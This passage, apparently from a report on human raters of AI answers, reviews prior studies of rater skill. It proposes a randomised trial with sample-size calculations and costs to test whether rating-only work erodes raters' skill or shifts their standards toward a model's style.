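None of these trials measured raters' own skill before and after months of work. In the closest, by Jain and colleagues, the pool of raters judged the full set of sentences with 75.1% accuracy in the first round and 82.7% in a later one, both without AI help. This suggests that practice at rating can improve judgement, but the researchers didn't follow the same individuals, and less accurate people may have dropped out. Yan tested the same trainee teachers before the experiment and about two weeks later, but they had answered only 12 questions in between.

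A trial that could test the whole worry would have four steps:

1. Test newly hired raters, under supervision and without AI, on solving problems in their field and on finding known errors in other people's answers.
2. Randomly assign half of them to rate answers only, and the other half to spend one hour in five solving problems themselves. Pay both groups the same for the same total hours.
3. Within each group, randomly assign raters to read answers from one of two models with different styles.
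4. Repeat the tests with new questions after three months, after six months and two months after the work ends. Pay people who leave early to take them too, and have everyone judge the same set of comparisons each time.

The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap of *d* standard deviations between two groups, a common rule of thumb gives

$$n \approx \frac{16\,(1-\rho^2)}{d^2}$$

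people in each group, where ρ is the correlation between a person's scores before and after. The table assumes a correlation of 0.7.

| Gap between the groups | People per group without a test beforehand | With a test beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 33 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 204 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 816 |

A gap of 0.2 is about what Liu and colleagues found for fractions in their experiment with a pretest. If a third of the raters couldn't be retested, the trial would need to start with about 300 people in each group. At 20 hours a week for six months, the mixed group would spend about 31,000 hours solving problems, which would cost about $1.6 million at $50 an hour. The company could recover some of that cost by using their solutions as example answers for training.

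If the raters who only rated became worse at solving problems but not at finding errors, their loss of skill would matter to them but have little effect on training. If they became worse at both and the mixed group did not, companies would have good reason to pay for regular practice. If raters' choices on the shared comparisons moved towards the style of the model they had been reading, that would show that judging a model's answers changes raters' standards, even if nobody's skill had declined.
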